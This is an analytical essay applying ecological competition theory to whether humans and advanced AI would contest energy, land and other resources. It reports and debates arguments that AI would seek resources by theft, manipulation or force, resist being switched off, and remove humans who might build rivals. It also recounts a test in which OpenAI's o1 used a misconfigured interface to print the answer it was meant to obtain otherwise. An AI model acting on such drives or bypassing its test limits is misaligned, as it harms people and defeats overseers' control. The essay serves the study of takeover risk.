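# Which limiting resources humans and advanced AI would contest

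## Limiting resources, exclusion and coexistence in ecology

A resource is limiting if a population would grow more with a larger supply of it. When the same resource limits two populations in the same place, ecologists expect one to eliminate the other, which they call competitive exclusion. Two populations can coexist through resource partitioning, which means using different resources, or using the same one in different places or at different times.

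Some people apply these ideas to artificial intelligence, arguing that advanced AI would displace humans as more capable species have displaced less capable ones. Advanced AI means systems able to do most of the work that humans do, including running and expanding their own physical supply chain. The argument depends on the often unstated premise that some resource would limit both humans and AI. The candidates are energy, land, raw materials, cooling water, human attention and political authority. Ecologists have worked out in some detail what exclusion requires, and those conditions determine how far the history of displaced species applies to each resource.

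### Gause's experiments

In the early 1930s the Russian biologist G. F. Gause grew species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, in small glass tubes (*The Struggle for Existence*, 1934). Each tube held five cubic centimetres of salt solution and a measured dose of bacteria as food. The bacteria did not multiply in the solution, and Gause replaced both every day, so food arrived at a constant rate. He started each tube with twenty individuals of one species or twenty each of two species. Every day he removed a tenth of the culture, counted the animals in it and destroyed them.

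When grown alone, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each multiplied along an S-shaped curve and levelled off at a population set by the food supply. When Gause doubled the bacteria they ate, the populations roughly doubled, from 105 to 195 units of volume for *P. aurelia* and from 64 to 137 for *P. caudatum*. When grown together on the smaller ration, both species increased for about five days, until they were eating everything he supplied. After that, *P. caudatum* dwindled away and *P. aurelia* took over its share.

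*P. caudatum* fared better beside a third species, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's biology textbook section *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources* describes how both survived in a medium containing bacteria and yeast. *P. caudatum* fed mainly on floating bacteria and *P. bursaria* mainly on yeast. Partitioning can also be much finer. *Competition Is a Negative Interaction in which Species Overlap in the Use* of a limiting resource, from the same textbook, describes bees that share the nectar of one desert agave. Honey bees feed where flowers are most abundant, bumblebees where they are moderately abundant, and carpenter bees where they are sparse.

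Some of Gause's other results complicate this account. The bacterium he used as food produced wastes that inhibited *P. caudatum*. In later cultures without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* grew faster and *P. aurelia* tolerated accumulated waste better, so either could win, depending on which trait mattered more. Gause also studied *Stylonychia pustulata*, another single-celled animal. When it was kept alone, it left some of its bacteria uneaten, and Gause thought its own waste limited it. Both *Paramecium* species nevertheless displaced it completely, and he did not establish why. One plausible reading is that food became scarce for *Stylonychia* only when a species that ate more shared the supply. If so, what limits a population living alone is a poor guide to what limits it among competitors.

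### The competition equations

Gause analysed his cultures with equations that the mathematicians Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka had worked out shortly before. For two species they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt is the rate at which the first one changes. The growth rate r₁ is how fast species 1 multiplies, per head, when it has plenty of room. The carrying capacity K₁ is the size at which species 1 levels off when it lives alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on the growth of species 1, relative to that of one more individual of species 1. If α₁₂ is 0.5, an additional individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1 half as much as an additional individual of species 1 does. The symbols r₂, K₂ and α₂₁ have the same meanings with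 the species exchanged.

Both species can persist if each can increase when it is rare and the other is at its carrying capacity. When a few individuals of species 1 arrive where species 2 has already grown to K₂, N₁ is close to zero and the bracket in the first equation becomes K₁ − α₁₂K₂, so species 1 increases only if α₁₂ < K₁/K₂. Likewise, species 2 can invade only if α₂₁ < K₂/K₁. If both inequalities hold, neither species can eliminate the other. When the carrying capacities are equal, this means each species hampers itself more than it hampers the other. If only one inequality holds, the species that can invade takes over. If neither holds, the winner depends on the starting numbers. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) applies this mutual-invasion test to simulated animals.

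Gause estimated that a given volume of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as the same volume of *P. aurelia*, or 0.61 times the other way round, and he used those two numbers as the competition coefficients. They are the ratios of the carrying capacities, 105/64 and 64/105, which puts the pair exactly on the boundary of the coexistence condition. On these numbers alone, any mixture of the two species could have persisted unchanged. The daily removal gave *P. aurelia* the advantage. If this removal acts as a steady loss of a tenth of each population per day, then with the growth rates that Gause fitted, about 1.12 for *P. aurelia* and 0.79 for *P. caudatum*, the first can replace its losses until the tube is about 91 percent full and the second only until it is about 87 percent full. *P. aurelia* therefore keeps growing after *P. caudatum* has begun to decline.

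The equations are limited because their coefficients describe the outcome of competition but not its cause. The ecologist David Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, calls such models nonmechanistic for this reason. Gause had met the problem in his work on yeast, where accumulating alcohol stopped growth before the sugar ran out. He tried to predict the coefficients from the alcohol that each species produced. With some air in the cultures he succeeded, getting 1.25 and 0.80 where the growth curves gave 1.25 and 0.85. Without air he predicted about 2.2 for a coefficient that turned out to be 3.15, and he suspected that other waste products also limited growth. The coefficients therefore change with conditions, and one can predict them only by knowing what limits growth. Since we cannot first measure them experimentally for humans and advanced AI, a theory that starts from the resource is more useful.

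### R*, the level that just sustains a population

Tilman defines a resource as anything a population consumes whose greater availability, over some range, raises the population's growth rate. For a single resource, the quantity that matters is R* (R-star), the lowest level of the resource at which a population can maintain itself.

A common formula for growth per head is rR/(R + k) − m. Here R is the amount of the resource available, r the highest possible growth rate, k the amount of resource at which growth reaches half of r, and m the rate of loss through death or removal. Setting growth to zero and solving for R gives:

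R* = mk/(r − m)

If consumers A and B both have k = 4 and m = 0.2, but r is 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, then R* is 0.8/0.8 = 1 for A and 0.8/0.4 = 2 for B. Living alone, each multiplies until it has drawn the resource down to its own R*. When they live together, A still grows at resource levels between 1 and 2, while B shrinks. Once the level settles at 1, B's growth rate is 0.6 × 1/5 − 0.2 = −0.08, so B loses 8 percent of its numbers per unit of time until A has excluded it completely.

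A richer supply would not save B, because it would only support more of A, which would bring the resource level back down to 1. The textbook chapter *Competition* derives the same break-even level in different notation and also concludes that the species that depletes the resource furthest displaces the other.

A consumer can have a low R* without growing fast. A third consumer with B's slow growth but a k of 1 would have an R* of 0.5 and would displace A. If A's losses rose from 0.2 to 0.5, its R* would rise to 4 and B would win. The population that can persist on the least of the contested resource, given its actual losses, wins this kind of contest, whatever its general capability.

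### Adding a second resource

Suppose now that A and B each need both of two resources, X and Y. X is the resource from the example above, and the figures for Y are invented to go with it.

| Consumer | Lowest X it can live on | Lowest Y it can live on | X and Y consumed, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 : 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 : 1 |

Both populations can hold steady only when X is at 2 and Y is at 3. At those levels, Y limits A and X limits B. Tilman showed that such a balance is stable only if each species consumes relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth, as A and B do here. The supply ratio of X to Y must also lie between the ratios in which the two species consume them.

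Suppose the habitat holds 10 of X and 11 of Y when neither species is using it, and each resource flows in faster the further it has been drawn down. The supply is then 8 above the balance point for each resource, a ratio of 1:1, and both species persist. If the habitat instead holds 22 of X and 8 of Y, the surplus is 20 of X to 5 of Y, which is more skewed toward X than even B's consumption. B multiplies until it has drawn X down to 2, which also lowers Y to about 1.3. A needs 3 of Y, so it dies out, even though X was limiting B and Y was limiting A. A population can therefore starve another by using a resource that does not limit its own growth.

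If A and B swap consumption habits, so that each takes mostly what the other is short of, the balance between them becomes unstable and the population that starts ahead wins. Consuming more than growth requires, which Tilman calls hoarding or luxury consumption, can shut out a competitor that would otherwise have survived.

He tested the theory on two freshwater diatoms, algae with silica shells. *Asterionella formosa* consumes about 87 parts of silicate for each part of phosphate, and *Cyclotella meneghiniana* about 6. In his cultures, *Asterionella* won where phosphate was scarce, *Cyclotella* won where silicate was scarce, and the two coexisted at intermediate ratios, in close agreement with the theory. The model also explained over 70 percent of the variation in their relative abundance along a nutrient gradient in Lake Michigan, assuming that both species died at the same rate and that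 nutrient levels were near steady. These results support the theory well for algae whose needs can be measured one nutrient at a time, but it is less clear how well it would predict competition between consumers that can change their needs.

### Need, substitution and denial

Using a resource is different from being limited by it. Gause quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who thought that living things struggle over the usable energy that becomes available as heat passes from the hot sun to the cold earth, and not over basic substances, which are plentiful in air, water and soil. That may be true of the biosphere as a whole, but it can be wrong in particular places, and the way to find out is to add some of a resource and see whether anything grows more. Tilman cites an experiment in which the botanist A. J. Willis added single nutrients to the vegetation on the sand dunes of Braunton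 Burrows in England. Of ten plant species, four increased with extra nitrogen, one with phosphorus and one with potassium. None of the six responded to more than one of these nutrients, although plants need all three.

Sometimes none of the shared resources is limiting. In *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Savile (1960) observed that related plants with extremely similar requirements often grow together in the harsher parts of the Arctic, because the physical environment overrides competition. Presumably the cold keeps the plants too few to run short of anything they share.

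The danger of a shortage also depends on whether another resource can be used instead. Tilman calls two resources essential with respect to each other if growth stops when either is missing, as with nitrogen and phosphorus for a plant. They are substitutable if either can sustain growth without the other, as with several chemical forms of nitrogen. Some resources fall between these cases. For example, many fruits can replace some of the seeds in an animal's diet by supplying calories, but they lack amino acids the animal needs, so it cannot breed on fruit alone.

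Switching to a substitute resource lets a species escape competition only if its rival does not make the same switch. In Tilman's model, when both consumers can substitute one resource for the other at a fixed rate and eat whatever they encounter, the two resources act as a single pool, and the range of conditions that allows coexistence narrows to a line. That range widens when the species' diets diverge, or when one can use a resource the other cannot, as nitrogen-fixing organisms use nitrogen from the air.

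All of this describes exploitation competition, in which each side affects the other only by using up the resource. In interference competition, one side keeps the other away from the resource by force or control. Macmillan describes a desert ant, *Conomyrma bicolor*, whose workers carry small stones to the nest entrance of a rival species and drop them in, up to 200 in five minutes. The rival temporarily stops foraging. R* doesn't predict the outcome of such a contest, because ants that can stop a rival from foraging don't need to be the better foragers.

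### When exclusion fails to happen

The best-known wording of the competitive exclusion principle is "complete competitors cannot coexist." Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, explains it with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their joint balance reaches two million dollars, the bank takes one million, from each in proportion to what he holds. Eventually the depositor earning 2.01 percent has everything. The argument is a deduction, and Hardin acknowledged that no observation could refute it by itself, because a believer who saw two species coexisting would look for a difference between them that he had missed. Cole's *Competitive Exclusion* (1960) objected within months that such a trite maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence.

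Cole's worry is reasonable if one treats the principle as a forecast, and the remedy is to spell out its conditions. Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2012), in *A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle*, quote a list by the ecologist Michael Palmer. Exclusion requires enough time, an environment that is constant over time and uniform in space, and a single resource that limits growth. Rare species must get no special advantage, the species must have the opportunity to compete, and no new members of the losing species may arrive from outside. The further a habitat departs from these conditions, the more species it can hold. Most habitats depart from them a good deal. Wang and Liu (2019), in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, remark that exclusion is rarely observed in nature, even though a classical proof, which they restate, shows that in a steady state there cannot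 be more consumer species than resources.

Plankton are the standard puzzle about coexistence. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked how tens of species of floating algae can live in the same well-mixed water when they need much the same nutrients and those nutrients are clearly scarce in summer. His main answer compares the time exclusion would take under constant conditions with the time the environment takes to change significantly. If exclusion is much faster, it runs to completion, as it does in a laboratory. If the two times are about equal, the season changes and favors another species before any one species has excluded the rest. If exclusion is much slower, it still proceeds, but among species that must each cope with the full range of conditions. Hutchinson thought that predators also helped maintain the mixture of species, as did vitamins that some algae release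 and others need, and, in lakes, the yearly return of species from the shallows.

In Stevenson's small-scale simulation, a faster-breeding invader always drove out the resident population when the environment was constant. This took 654 generations on average, or 1,223 if the invader bred somewhat more slowly. When summers and winters were added, the two populations could coexist, but only within narrow ranges of season length and breeding rate.

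Other exceptions appear in mathematical models. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species live on four resources, and pointed out that earlier proofs had assumed that growth increases linearly with the resource. In a grid simulation by Kalmykov and Kalmykov, up to four species coexisted on one resource. Their result depends on how the offspring are spaced and where the first individuals are placed, and it disappears if the grid has an odd number of cells per side.

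Most of these exceptions seem to rescue competitors that are closely matched, or that changing conditions favour by turns. When one rival has a large and lasting advantage, there is less time for a change of season to prevent exclusion, as Stevenson's two invaders suggest. If humans and advanced AI did share a limiting resource, it would probably be unwise to count on coexisting as plankton do. Hardin noted that people avoid exclusion in other ways. Firms survive by selling slightly different products, and societies pass antimonopoly laws to stop competition from ending in monopoly.

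### Four tests for a contested resource

For each of the six candidates, from energy to political authority, the ecology suggests four questions.

1. **Do both sides need it?** If only one does, as only *P. bursaria* relied on yeast, there is nothing to contest. The same goes for a resource that both need but draw from places far enough apart.

2. **Does it limit both?** The evidence to look for is of the Braunton Burrows kind, a change in growth when the supply changes. *Stylonychia* is a reason to ask about a world that already contains both populations, since a resource that is ample for humans today might not stay so. The human counterpart of R* is the subsistence level, the income or resources below which a human population cannot maintain itself. Where people buy what they live on, the price of a fixed factor such as land, whose supply does not grow when its price rises, can do the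 work that depletion does in a culture tube.

3. **Can either side substitute something else?** This has to be asked of humans and AI separately. An alternative that only one of them can use relieves the contest, and one that both can use may just enlarge the pool they are fighting over.

4. **Can one side deny it to the other?** If so, the side that could live on less may still lose. Denial can work in either direction, and at least to begin with the power stations, the mines and the courts are in human hands.

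## The case that advanced AI would use all available matter and energy

*Paramecium caudatum* and *P. bursaria* could share a tube because each left most of the other's food alone. Some AI researchers and philosophers think that advanced AI would instead use all the matter and energy it could get. They argue that more of both would help with almost any goal an AI system might have, so whatever humans live on would be useful to it too. On this view, no division of resources between humans and AI would last, and the outcome depends very little on the AI's goals or on whether it bears humans any ill will.

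### Why almost any goal calls for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. By drives he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to get hold of other machines, because more hardware would let it play more or better chess. Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do work. The robot's goal gives it no reason to avoid harming others to get them.

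Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with refining this in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis. A convergent instrumental goal is useful for almost any final goal, and the standard example is acquiring energy and materials. The thesis predicts outcomes better than methods. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare it to playing against a very strong chess program, where you can be confident the program will win but cannot guess its next move.

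Proponents argue that even an agent with modest goals, such as one that cares only about one small place, could use energy from elsewhere to compute better plans for that place or to build defences around it. The benefit might be slight, but so might the effort, if a single self-copying probe could do the gathering. Gathering more may not be worthwhile, however, if the equipment takes a lot of resources to build or if equally strong rivals already hold what is available.

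A later text on Omohundro's website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways such a system might obtain what others have. The system would also have reason to develop new sources, such as solar and fusion energy, and to waste less. In Tilman's terms, greater efficiency lowers a consumer's R*, which makes the consumer a stronger competitor. Greater efficiency reduces total consumption only if the consumer's demand has a limit.

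The argument depends heavily on the step from having a goal to maximizing it, which Omohundro supports with the expected utility theorem from economics. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. He presents the theorem as showing that an agent can lose resources and get nothing it values in return unless it acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever being better off by your own standards, and anyone who notices can charge you for each leg. Omohundro expects a system that can modify itself to look for such flaws and remove them when doing so doesn't take too many resources, until it behaves much like a maximizer.

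### A formal version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, turned the argument into a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of regions, each in some state, and at each time step the agent chooses an action in every region. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. An action may use up resources, leave them intact or produce new ones. Resources can include technology as well as matter and energy.

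At the end the agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up the scores of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent carries out an available plan with the highest possible score. It is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same in every state. Suppose humans live in region h and the agent is indifferent to h. The regions are independent except that resources can move between them, so the agent's only reason to act in h is to get resources for use elsewhere.

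The paper calls an opportunity of this kind a "cheap lunch", a course of action that may need resources to start but doesn't permanently use any up, and that eventually yields new ones. Its example is solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Let u be the best score the agent can reach in the regions other than h with no outside resources. Suppose a cheap lunch in region h would supply the resources the agent needs for another plan in those other regions, with score U(b). If U(b) is greater than u, every optimal strategy includes at least one resource-producing action in h.

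A second version of the theorem covers an agent that does care about the region to some extent. If the state of h can change the agent's total score by at most Δuₕ, the same conclusion follows whenever

U(b) > u + Δuₕ

The proof compares total scores. A strategy that draws nothing from h scores at most u elsewhere, plus the best possible score for h. The plan that uses h scores U(b) elsewhere, plus at least the lowest possible score for h. Those two scores for h differ by at most Δuₕ, so the plan that uses h scores higher overall if it gains more than Δuₕ elsewhere.

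Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent can score 100 points without the human region's resources and 101 with them. An agent indifferent to the state of the region takes the resources, as does one whose score depends on that state by at most half a point. If the state matters by two points, the agent may leave the region alone, but the theorem does not guarantee this, because the agent might prefer the region rearranged.

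The theorem proves only that the agent will take some action in region h to gain resources. That action need not be destructive, since buying something from the people there would count. The stronger claim, that the agent will strip the region, comes from a toy example called the Bit Universe.

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of m bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives each region a weight that sets how much the 1s there count. If the human region has a weight of zero and the other regions contain at least m zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the human region, or all but one. If the human region has a positive weight, the agent sets its bits to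 1 or burns them, and leaves at most a single 0. The inhabitants presumably need some of those bits to be 0, so they do badly even if the agent values their region highly.

Much of the argument depends on the proviso about m zeros. Say the human region holds 100 ordered bits, and only 40 zeros remain in the regions the agent cares about. The agent can turn them all into 1s by burning 40 human bits, and it gains nothing by burning the other 60. If 500 zeros remain instead, it has a use for all 100 bits. Energy is a limiting resource for the agent in the second case, but in the first it stops being one before the human region is used up. The model therefore assumes an agent that has more left to do than the human region could power. It does not show that having a goal is enough to create unlimited demand.

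Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will leave a region alone in two circumstances: when taking the region's resources uses up more than it gains, or when the agent's own goals give it a strong enough reason not to interfere. They think the first is implausible for Earth. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, equal to about ten days of that sunlight. The agent could use the energy in living matter only once, so the lasting gain would come from the sunlight. Space contains far more energy, but that gives the agent no reason to spare Earth, because it can take both. The agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would.

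The paper acknowledges that its model is simplified. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real algorithm can do, and it stands outside the physical world it acts on. It can deal with other agents only if it can predict the results of its actions in the regions that contain them. This last simplification matters for a contest between populations, because the model represents a human region that resists only as a region that takes more resources to act in.

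Philosophers have since disputed how much such results predict. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad is sceptical of the model and of several other attempts to formalise the idea. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds no better than even odds that the choices of an agent with randomly selected desires would promote resource acquisition. One could object that resources are valuable mainly for the later choices they make possible, which a model of a single choice leaves out. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks it may have little predictive use, since one cannot always rank an agent's options by the power they offer. This problem seems less serious for raw energy than for power in general, because it is easy to tell which of two solar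 farms produces more electricity, while it is often hard to tell which of two alliances would leave an agent more powerful.

### No separate digital realm

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* that the digital realm doesn't exist apart from physical infrastructure. Even an AI that cared only about software, and not about fields or rivers, would need chips, which someone has to make, power and cool.

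Proponents support this with human examples. People evolved above ground and have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres down, yet they dig enormous pit mines to get metal. Nobody eats silage, which is fermented grass, but farmers make a great deal of it for cattle. Humans use far more things than they value for their own sake. Similarly, an AI with purely digital aims could still have a use for matter and energy, either to build more processors or to build probes that collect more of both.

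This argument seems right, and it rules out the idea that AI and humans would have no needs in common. But a shared need does not make a resource limiting, as the dune plants at Braunton Burrows showed. A program that could achieve its aims with the output of a single power station would use physical resources without running short of any. The argument also doesn't establish whether an AI would get its supplies from the land that humans occupy or from somewhere else, such as orbit.

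### The sunlight argument

Someone who grants all of this may still object that superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than humans) will leave Earth alone because nearly all the solar system's matter and energy is elsewhere. Yudkowsky attributes this argument to people who want AI development to go faster. He replied to it in a September 2024 thread, republished as MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

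The argument starts with geometry. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius r at a distance d, and sunlight spreads over a sphere of that radius. The share Earth intercepts is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

With Earth's radius r at 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun d at 150 billion metres, Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. If an AI built a Dyson shell, a set of collectors surrounding the Sun and capturing its output, the collectors would give off the energy again as infrared heat, which plants cannot use. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach it, and so give up that fraction of the Sun's output.

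Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could give away that sum without noticing, but that is no reason to expect him to do so. He would need a reason to pay, such as getting something in return. Humans might likewise offer an AI their labour, but Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee that this labour would be worth the sunlight needed to sustain it.

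Keeping only human bodies running would take even less energy. A body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or less than a twentieth of a cent on Arnault's scale. It is a minimum, because it counts the energy in food but not the much larger amount of light needed to grow it. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the companion to the book, argues that the AI would spare even this smaller amount only if it preferred that outcome, or its consequences, to everything else it could do with the energy.

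Leaving the gap would probably sacrifice more than the geometry suggests. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would circle the Sun faster than Earth does, so a gap that follows Earth would have to keep moving through them. The owner would also have to aim waste heat away from Earth to avoid overheating it. More important, the tiny fraction applies to an owner that already has the Sun. For an AI that had not yet left Earth, nearly everything within reach would be on Earth, including oceans it could use as coolant. Sparing Earth might delay that AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares think time is valuable because distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach.

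### What the size of the solar system can and cannot do

Let c be the share of its income that the owner would lose by sparing Earth, and v the largest share it would give up to do so, for whatever reason. The owner spares Earth if v is greater than c. A larger solar system makes c smaller but does not change v. If v is zero, the owner will not spare Earth at any positive c, however small, so the solar system's size alone does not protect humans. Soares uses the same reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?*, pointing out that an indifferent AI never has to choose between harvesting the Sun and harvesting the biosphere. It would harvest each if the yield were greater than the resources needed to collect it.

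Yudkowsky also asks why the solar system would need to be large if AI did care about humans, since a fraction of Earth's own sunlight would be enough. Its size would not help humans if AI did not care about them at all, but it would help a great deal if AI cared slightly. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so an AI willing to give up a millionth of that output could spare more than two thousand times the amount needed. If the AI had only Earth's resources, giving up a millionth of them would do very little for humans.

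Most of the criticism in the LessWrong discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* concerns v. Commenters noted that Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77. Defenders answered that he gave it to causes he had chosen, which was the point of the comparison. One critic preferred an analogy in which Arnault takes over a company that was earning you $77 a year and makes billions from it, and you then ask to keep your $77. People do seem more willing to let others keep what they already have than to grant random requests. Arithmetic can't settle whether an AI would share that inclination, because that depends on its values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, are sympathetic to a critic's similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without obliterating every competitor, partly because they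 may place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

The argument therefore requires, among other things, an AI so indifferent to humans that it has almost no reason to spare them, whether from kindness or for practical benefit. A commenter in the same discussion objected that the argument assumes the AI would lose nothing by overpowering humans. If people could do enough damage in resisting, an AI that cared nothing for them might still lose less by leaving a gap in the shell than by fighting a war. Soares would reply that an AI would have reason to remove humans who could cause trouble, since they might build a rival superintelligence. That reason would apply even where no resource is scarce.

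The argument also assumes that the AI's demand has no limit. An AI that got all it wanted from half of the Sun's output would gain nothing by capturing the last of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and leaving it alone would save some work. Such an AI could still be dangerous if it were indifferent to humans, since it might happen to put its collectors on Earth's side of the Sun or ruin the planet while getting started. But it would lack the motive that, according to the argument, makes the outcome nearly certain. The companion page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* replies that an AI with many goals would still have unlimited demand if just one of them could never be fully satisfied.

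### Whether AI systems would be maximizers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts accepts that a maximizer would be dangerous in the way described. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds. However, she doubts that AI systems with goals would have to be maximizers.

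A system can tend to bring about some result without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace describes a range of systems that keep your room at 68 degrees. A thermostat is at one end, a system that also works the windows is further along, and one that buys research and builds a mining empire is at the far end. She calls systems that push toward goals without maximizing "pseudo-agents". For example, a house-tidying robot could follow a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation. It would reliably tidy the house without searching for strange new ways to make houses tidier.

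She also doubts that commercial pressure leads all the way to maximizers. If it is hard to specify exactly what you want, a machine that pursues your instructions to the limit will often do things you dislike, and you will pay more for one that does not. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Self-correction is not certain to produce a maximizer either, since a system with circular preferences may adjust one of them and still have circular preferences. Many goals are also short-term. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to become a better player, which is a fairly direct answer to Omohundro's robot.

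Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Yudkowsky offers such a version in the sunlight thread, starting from the kind of AI that companies want to sell. He argues that systems that can cure diseases or do new engineering have to notice errors, back up and try other routes, and that training that rewards success on hard problems rewards this persistence. He cites a security test in which the program that OpenAI's 2024 model o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky also argues that a company that built an easygoing system would keep working on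 a more profitable one, and that other companies would continue even if it stopped.

The episode is decent evidence of persistence, but little evidence of how much a model would demand. The task was to obtain one short piece of text, and a model can go to great lengths for a small, fixed thing without seeking more of it afterwards. The opposite objection applies to Grace's house-tidying robot, which may represent a machine for routine chores well, but not a system that has to run and expand its own supply chain in conditions nobody wrote rules for.

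Yudkowsky has another reply that does not depend on what companies sell. An agent content with a good enough result could reach it by building a maximizer to do the work, so laziness may not last. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same difficulty. The argument does not establish how often this would happen. Grace treats the matter as empirical, since the pressures toward maximizing have finite strength, disaster requires a particular degree of maximizing, and nobody has measured either.

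The view could be right even if not every AI system were a maximizer. If most had limited aims and one did not, that one would keep expanding after the others stopped. How far it got would depend on who held the matter and energy by then, and whether they could stop it from taking them.

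## The case that AI would outbid humans for land and energy

AI systems, or the companies that own them, might get land and energy by paying more than humans can afford, without seizing anything. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this possibility in a passage of his book *Robot* (1998), which the computer scientist Bill Joy quotes in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec expected that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for "matter, energy, and space" and push the price of all three beyond human reach. He thought superior robots would affect humans as northern mammals affected South America's marsupials after an isthmus rose and joined the Americas. The northern mammals had slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, and they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years.

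In this account, humans are outbid without anyone wanting to harm them, because they buy land and energy in the same markets as the robot industries. The argument therefore assumes less than the one about maximizers. Companies with human owners would bid the same way if running AI were profitable enough. But the argument does assume that supply can't keep up with demand and that human incomes fall behind prices.

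### Wages and the rent on food

Land has limited the human population before. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, when technology barely improved and land was the scarce input. Each additional worker added less to output than the last, and the population grew until an extra worker added just enough to live on. Industrialisation then made labour the scarce input, and wages rose. Advanced AI could make labour plentiful again, because factories can build more AI workers.

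Suppose, using invented numbers, that an island has 100 hectares of land and 100 workers, and that it takes half a hectare to feed one person for a year. The island's output is proportional to the square root of the product of land and workers. Workers as a group receive half of the output and landowners receive the other half. Then AI workers arrive, each able to do exactly what a human worker does.

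| Workers, human and AI | Yearly wage | Yearly rent on the land that feeds one person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 200 | $14,100 | $14,100 |
| 400 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 |

The wage never reaches zero, and employers would still hire any human who applied. But once the workforce passes 200, someone who owns no land can't earn enough to eat. The winner in this market is whoever can still break even at the highest rent, much as the winner in Gause's tubes was the species that could keep growing on the least food.

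General progress doesn't make food land affordable. If the island became ten times as productive at everything except growing food, the wage at 400 workers would rise to $100,000, but the rent on a person's food land would rise to $200,000. People could buy ten times as many manufactured goods and still go hungry. Growing the same food on a tenth of the land would let them afford to eat, because the rent would be $2,000 and the wage would still be the original $10,000.

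Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from January 2025 by a research organisation that studies trends in AI, makes the argument with a more general formula:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour, K capital such as factories and roads, and W land, which stays fixed. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If labour and capital both grow by a factor g, the wage is multiplied by g⁻ᶜ. When c is 0.1, labour and capital have to grow a thousandfold to halve the wage, and an innovation that doubled productivity would cancel the loss.

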